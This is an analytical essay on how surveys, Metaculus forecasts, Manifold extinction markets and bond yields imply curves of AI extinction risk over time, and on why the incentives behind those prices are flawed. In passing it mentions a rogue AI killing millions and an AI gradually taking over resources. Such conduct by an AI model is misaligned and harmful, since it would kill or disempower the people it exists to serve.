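A survey in February 2026 asked how likely an existential catastrophe was and when AGI would arrive. The respondents were 59 leaders and researchers in AI safety and existential risk who were about to attend a summit on the subject and agreed to share their answers. Their median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The survey defined AGI as AI able to do more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median year for a 50% chance of AGI was 2033. Among the 48 who answered an optional question about a 25% chance, the median was 2030.

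These answers give two points on the arrival curve and one on the risk curve. Drawing a yearly curve also requires assumptions about when AGI arrives if it hasn't by 2033, and about how long after its arrival catastrophe happens. For arrivals, we assume that the rate between 2030 and 2033 continues, so that each year AGI arrives in about 13% of the futures that don't yet have it. The table shows three possible assumptions about the timing of catastrophe, each chosen to give a 25% risk by 2100.

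| Danger after arrival | Risk by 2033 | By 2040 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate step | 12.5% | 20% | 24% | 25% |
| Lasts ten years on average | 3% | 10% | 18% | 25% |
| Constant hazard with no end | 0.7% | 2.8% | 6.5% | 25% |

The risk by 2033 differs by a factor of about seventeen between the first and last rows, although all three rows fit the published medians. The medians may not match any one respondent's answers, and the risk question wasn't limited to AI. One respondent thought full extinction would be fairly hard to bring about and expected most of the risk to come from indirect effects of technology, such as nuclear war after a collapse of civilization.

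People with earlier AGI dates tended to give higher risks, but the correlation was weak (−0.25) and, with 59 respondents, barely distinguishable from zero. If it is real, longer exposure can explain only a little of it. Half of the respondents gave a 50% date between 2031 and 2036, which leaves 64 to 69 years before 2100. Under a constant hazard, the earlier date would raise the risk by at most about 8% in relative terms, for example from 25% to 27%. Much larger differences between people with earlier and later dates would have to come from beliefs about how dangerous an early arrival is, or from a general pessimism that affects both answers.

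## What prediction platforms and markets imply

Prediction platforms publish forecasts for more dates than most surveys do, and forecasters can revise them at any time. On Metaculus, they compete for a score rather than money. In Metaculus' *If there is an artificial intelligence catastrophe this century* (2019), forecasters predict the date of the catastrophe, assuming one happens. A catastrophe means an AI failure that cuts the human population by at least 10% within five years. In October 2025, the median of 164 forecasters was April 2036, with a 25% chance of catastrophe by September 2029 and a 75% chance by December 2051.

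To turn these dates into a risk curve, we also need the probability that the catastrophe happens. In November 2025, a page by the Metaculus user jzima (2017) listed a 35% chance that, before 2100, the population would shrink by at least 10% within five years. Metaculus forecasters gave a 27% chance that AI would be the cause if such a catastrophe happened. Multiplying the two gives 9.5%, so each of the date forecast's four equally likely periods carries a risk of about 2.4%.

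| Period | Average annual risk of an AI catastrophe |
|---|---|
| October 2025 to September 2029 | 0.6% |
| September 2029 to April 2036 | 0.36% |
| April 2036 to December 2051 | 0.15% |
| December 2051 to 2100 | 0.05% |

The annual risk in these forecasts falls to about a twelfth of its starting level. Under a low constant hazard, it would stay nearly flat once dangerous AI existed in most futures, so the forecasts fit a step risk or a fairly short period of danger much better.

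### Catastrophe dates and arrival dates

In 2025, forecasters on Metaculus gave at least an even chance that AGI would arrive before 2030, depending on the definition. They thought the most likely years for a catastrophe were 2027 to 2030. The AGI and catastrophe forecasts peak at roughly the same time, as expected for a step risk, but the catastrophe forecast has a longer tail. Only about a quarter of the probability of catastrophe falls before 2030, compared with about half of the probability of AGI's arrival.

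A short delay between arrival and catastrophe would explain the difference. Suppose half of all arrivals are spread evenly from 2025 to the end of 2029, every arrival is equally dangerous, and the delay is exponentially distributed, as under a constant hazard. With an average delay of about three years, a quarter of the catastrophes would then happen before 2030.

Metaculus forecasters think AGI is more dangerous the earlier it arrives, though. Earlier in 2025, they put the existential risk at 50% if AGI arrived between 2025 and 2030, 29% for the 2030s, 12% for 2040 to 2060 and 8% after that. By November, the last two figures had risen to 16% and 15%. With half of the arrivals before 2030, the earlier figures imply that those early arrivals account for at least 63% of the total risk, even if all the others come in the 2030s. The average delay then has to be at least four years.

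AI catastrophe could still be a step risk if the danger comes only with superintelligence. In November 2025, Metaculus forecasters expected the first superintelligence to arrive 28.7 months after a weak AGI.

Forecasts of extinction suggest a longer delay, but not a danger that lasts for centuries. Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022) asks when the last human will die. In October 2025, the median forecast was February 2046. If dangerous AI arrived in 2030 and carried the running example's hazard of 0.16% a year, the median date for an extinction before 2300 would be about 2150.

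The forecast by will_aldred's respondents was a 2% chance of extinction within five years of AGI. In the same month, *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000* (lbiii, 2024) also had a combined forecast of 2%. If AGI arrives in 2035 and the hazard stays constant, a 2% risk in the first five years grows to about 23% by 2100. The forecast for 2100 is much lower than that, so the two forecasts together suggest that nearly all the danger comes soon after AGI arrives.

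But different groups of people answered the two questions, and both groups were small (142 and 76 people). Earlier in 2025, the forecast for five years after AGI was 7%, while the forecast for the whole century was already 2%. These forecasts are hard to reconcile unless AGI is unlikely to arrive this century, which few Metaculus forecasters believed.

The date forecast has also changed suspiciously little. On Metaculus, its median was June 2036 in December 2024 and had moved only two months earlier by October 2025. Three new forecasters joined in that time, so some of the probability for the late 2020s may come from people who haven't looked at the question for years. Meanwhile, in Metaculus' *Ragnarök Question Series* (2018), the chance that AI would be the cause of a global catastrophe rose from 30% in October 2024 to 40% in 2025, then fell to 27%.

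Scores also give forecasters little reason to be accurate about extinction, because nobody would be alive afterward to receive a bad one. Some forecasters have joked about giving low probabilities for this reason.

### Extinction prices on Manifold

People on the prediction market Manifold trade mostly with play money called mana. A YES share pays one mana if the event happens, a NO share pays one mana if it doesn't, and the price of YES serves as the event's probability. Manifold users have created a series of markets on whether AI will wipe out humanity before a given year.

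In January 2025, the related markets listed with Manifold's *Public opinion, late 2025* included markets on extinction before 2026, priced at 1%, and before 2030, priced at 4%. On one day later that year, the prices were 5% for 2030 and between 12% and 13% for 2060, 2080, 2100 and 2150. The most recent prices come from Accrue's *Manifold Creator*, on a website that republishes Manifold data. The price for 2040 was 8% on June 10, 2026, and Accrue listed a price of 14% for 2100 two days later. The table converts each set of prices into average hazards.

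| Prices from | Period | Average hazard per year |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | Until 2026 | 1.0% |
| January 2025 | 2026–2030 | 0.8% |
| Later in 2025 | 2030–2060 | 0.3% |
| Later in 2025 | 2060–2150 | About 0.01% at most |
| June 2026 | Until 2040 | 0.6% |
| June 2026 | 2040–2100 | 0.1% |

Taken at face value, this is the curve of a step risk with some delay. The danger is greatest in the next few years, and almost none of it comes after 2060. The prices also pass the simplest consistency test, because within each set extinction by a later date is never less likely than extinction by an earlier one.

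Other Manifold prices fail that test. In 2025, traders gave a 56% chance that an AI disaster would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55% chance that one would kill at least 1,000. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because any disaster that kills 10,000 people also kills 1,000. In April 2025, the price for at least 10,000 deaths before 2040 was 36%, on Manifold's *Does an AI disaster kill at least 10,000,000 people before 2040?* Fewer than 15 people had traded in most of these markets.

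A commenter on Manifold's market on human extinction from any cause before 2030 noticed that it was priced lower than a market on extinction caused by AI. He blamed poor incentives and the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more likely than a broader one that includes it. He also multiplied five Metaculus forecasts and got a 3.6% chance of extinction by AI this decade, although the Metaculus forecast for extinction from any cause by 2100 was only 1.4%.

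Some markets imply a different shape of curve. In February 2026, a Manifold market on when a rogue AI will cause at least a million deaths gave a 78% chance of this happening by 2100. The implied hazard rises from 0.8% a year between 2050 and 2075 to 3.5% a year between 2075 and 2100. That looks like a growing state risk, but the market had only eight traders.

### Why nobody corrects the prices

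In an ordinary market, a trader who sees a wrong price can make money by correcting it. This doesn't work in extinction markets, because anyone who buys YES and is right will not be alive to collect. A reply to Kendiukhov's *AI Doom Markets* therefore calls such markets "mana-weighted polls".

Even in a market that can pay both sides, the wait for payment matters. Suppose a trader thinks the probability of a disaster is 8% whatever the deadline, as someone who expected a step risk might once arrivals had stopped. She can earn 3% a year elsewhere, and for simplicity the market pays only at the deadline. A payment of one mana in T years is worth 1.03^(−T) to her today, so she buys YES only if its price is below

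0.08 × 1.03^(−T)

and buys NO only if the price of YES is above

1 − 0.92 × 1.03^(−T)

Between these two prices, she has no reason to trade.

Extinction is different. She never buys YES in order to hold it until the deadline. If she cares only about mana she will live to spend, NO is a safe investment however likely extinction is, because she will certainly receive the payment in every future that matters to her. She therefore buys NO whenever the price of YES is above

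1 − 1.03^(−T)

| Years until deadline | Disaster with survivors: buys YES below | Disaster with survivors: buys NO above | Extinction: buys NO above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8% | 10.7% | 2.9% |
| 10 | 6.0% | 31.5% | 25.6% |
| 20 | 4.4% | 49.1% | 44.6% |
| 70 | 1.0% | 88.4% | 87.4% |

In a market on a disaster with survivors, a trader will correct the price for a deadline one year away until it is nearly right, but she will leave almost any price alone if the deadline is seventy years away. If prices stay near the lower limit of the range she leaves alone, they fall as the deadline gets later, which a cumulative probability cannot do. If they stay near the upper limit, they rise steeply, and an observer would infer a large state risk where the trader expects a step risk.

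The extinction column has exactly the form of a constant hazard. If every trader thought extinction was impossible but wanted a return of 3% a year, they would stop buying NO at these prices, and the curve would look like a permanent hazard of just under 3% a year. Prices that reflect only the return traders want can therefore be mistaken for a belief in state risk.

The actual prices on Manifold don't have this shape. Someone who bought NO in June 2026 and held it would earn about 0.6% a year until 2040, or 0.2% a year until 2100, provided humanity survived. People have evidently bought NO for returns close to zero, perhaps because they want to record an opinion and don't much care about the mana. So a required return hasn't created the flat part of the curve. But trading for such low returns also means that the flat part is no more reliable than any other poll. A trader who required 3%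 a year would have no reason to correct the price for 2100 anywhere between zero and 89%.

Distant markets also have few traders, including Manifold's extinction markets for every century up to the year 3000. In Kendiukhov's market on how AI would kill everyone, the most popular answer was a gradual takeover of resources, which doesn't clearly fit a sudden danger either.

Eliezer Yudkowsky tried to fix the incentives with a market on extinction before 2030 that ends early and returns everyone's stake. Traders keep their gains or losses from price changes, so YES buyers can profit while still alive. In 2025, the price was 13%, compared with 5% in the ordinary market for the same event. The gap might come from the better incentives, or from Yudkowsky's readers being more worried than other traders. His design also rewards people for guessing what later traders will think, which is only indirectly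 a forecast of extinction.

Markets on disasters that leave survivors avoid part of the problem. But in a comment on Manifold's *Before 2030 AI causes death of more than 5% of humans*, Yudkowsky pointed out that most AI disasters of that size would kill everyone. The market can pay out on YES only in the few remaining cases, which may happen at different dates from the rest.

### Interest rates

People who expect a catastrophe can act on that belief by borrowing in the bond market and spending the money while they are alive. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *AGI and the EMH*, argue that this behaviour would raise real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. "EMH" stands for the efficient market hypothesis, the idea that market prices reflect what investors collectively know.

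A benign AI would also raise interest rates. *Pricing Transformative AI* (2025) explains that if people expect to be much richer later, an extra dollar then is worth less to them than a dollar now. So they want to save less and borrow more, and borrowers have to offer a higher rate. The effect should appear even in US Treasury bonds, which have no direct connection with AI.

Real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low when Chow and colleagues wrote. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive within that time or markets were badly underestimating how soon it would come.

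In a standard model, the real yield on a bond that pays in t years is

real yield = ρ + γg − ln(1 − R(t)) / t

Here ρ measures people's impatience, g is the growth rate of consumption, and γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The last term is the average hazard until year t, counting only extinction as the catastrophe. In principle, we could infer the whole risk curve from the yields of bonds with different maturities. The table shows how much the risk in the running example would add to yields if growth stayed the same.

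| Maturity | Step risk of 10% per arrival | Constant hazard of 0.16% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0.83 points | 0.06 points |
| 30 years | 0.28 points | 0.11 points |
| 50 years | 0.17 points | 0.11 points |

A step risk in the next ten years raises short-term yields most, because a longer bond spreads the same danger over more years. A state risk adds slightly more to long-term yields than to short-term ones. Investors could hardly notice an effect of a tenth of a percentage point among everything else that moves interest rates, so low long-term rates are no evidence against a small state risk. They are better evidence against an early step with a very high p, because with p at 1 the running example would add 5.4 percentage points to the 30-year yield.

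Even a large rise in interest rates would be weak evidence of catastrophe risk, because expected growth also raises rates. Suppose that by year ten AI has doubled people's consumption wherever it has arrived safely, and that well-being rises with the logarithm of consumption. An extra dollar is then worth half as much in those futures and nothing in futures where everyone is dead. If AI had the same 80% chance of arriving but no risk of causing extinction, the ten-year yield would rise by 5.1 percentage points. With a 10% risk of extinction per arrival, it would rise by 5.8 points. It would also rise by 5.8 points if AI never killed anyone but made people 2.2 times as rich rather than twice as rich.

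In this example, interest rates mainly reflect when AI arrives, regardless of whether it turns out well or badly. Nobody could forecast the growth from AI accurately enough to detect the extra 0.7 percentage points that come from the risk of extinction. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow et al., 2023) also accepts that the prospect of either outcome would push rates in the same direction. Share prices don't easily distinguish the two outcomes, because faster growth raises expected profits while higher interest rates reduce what those profits are worth today.

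Competition for wealth could raise interest rates further. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models a world in which AI takes over work and the income goes to whoever controls the AI. A household's share of AI labour depends on its wealth when the AI is invented, so people compete to be rich before then. This competition raises one-year interest rates to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without it. Rates again rise because people expect AI to arrive, with no catastrophe involved.

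Rates might stay low even when AI is close. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth "is not really one thing", so its effect on rates is uncertain. If AI mainly brought new products that people were willing to wait for, such as treatments that added decades to their lives, they might save more to afford them.

The link between extinction and borrowing is doubtful too. Someone who spends everything because the world may end will be poor if it doesn't. People might sensibly plan for the futures in which they survive and ignore the rest, like the trader who treats NO as a safe investment. If everyone did this, the hazard term would disappear from the formula, and bond prices would carry no information about when extinction might come, even if traders were well informed.
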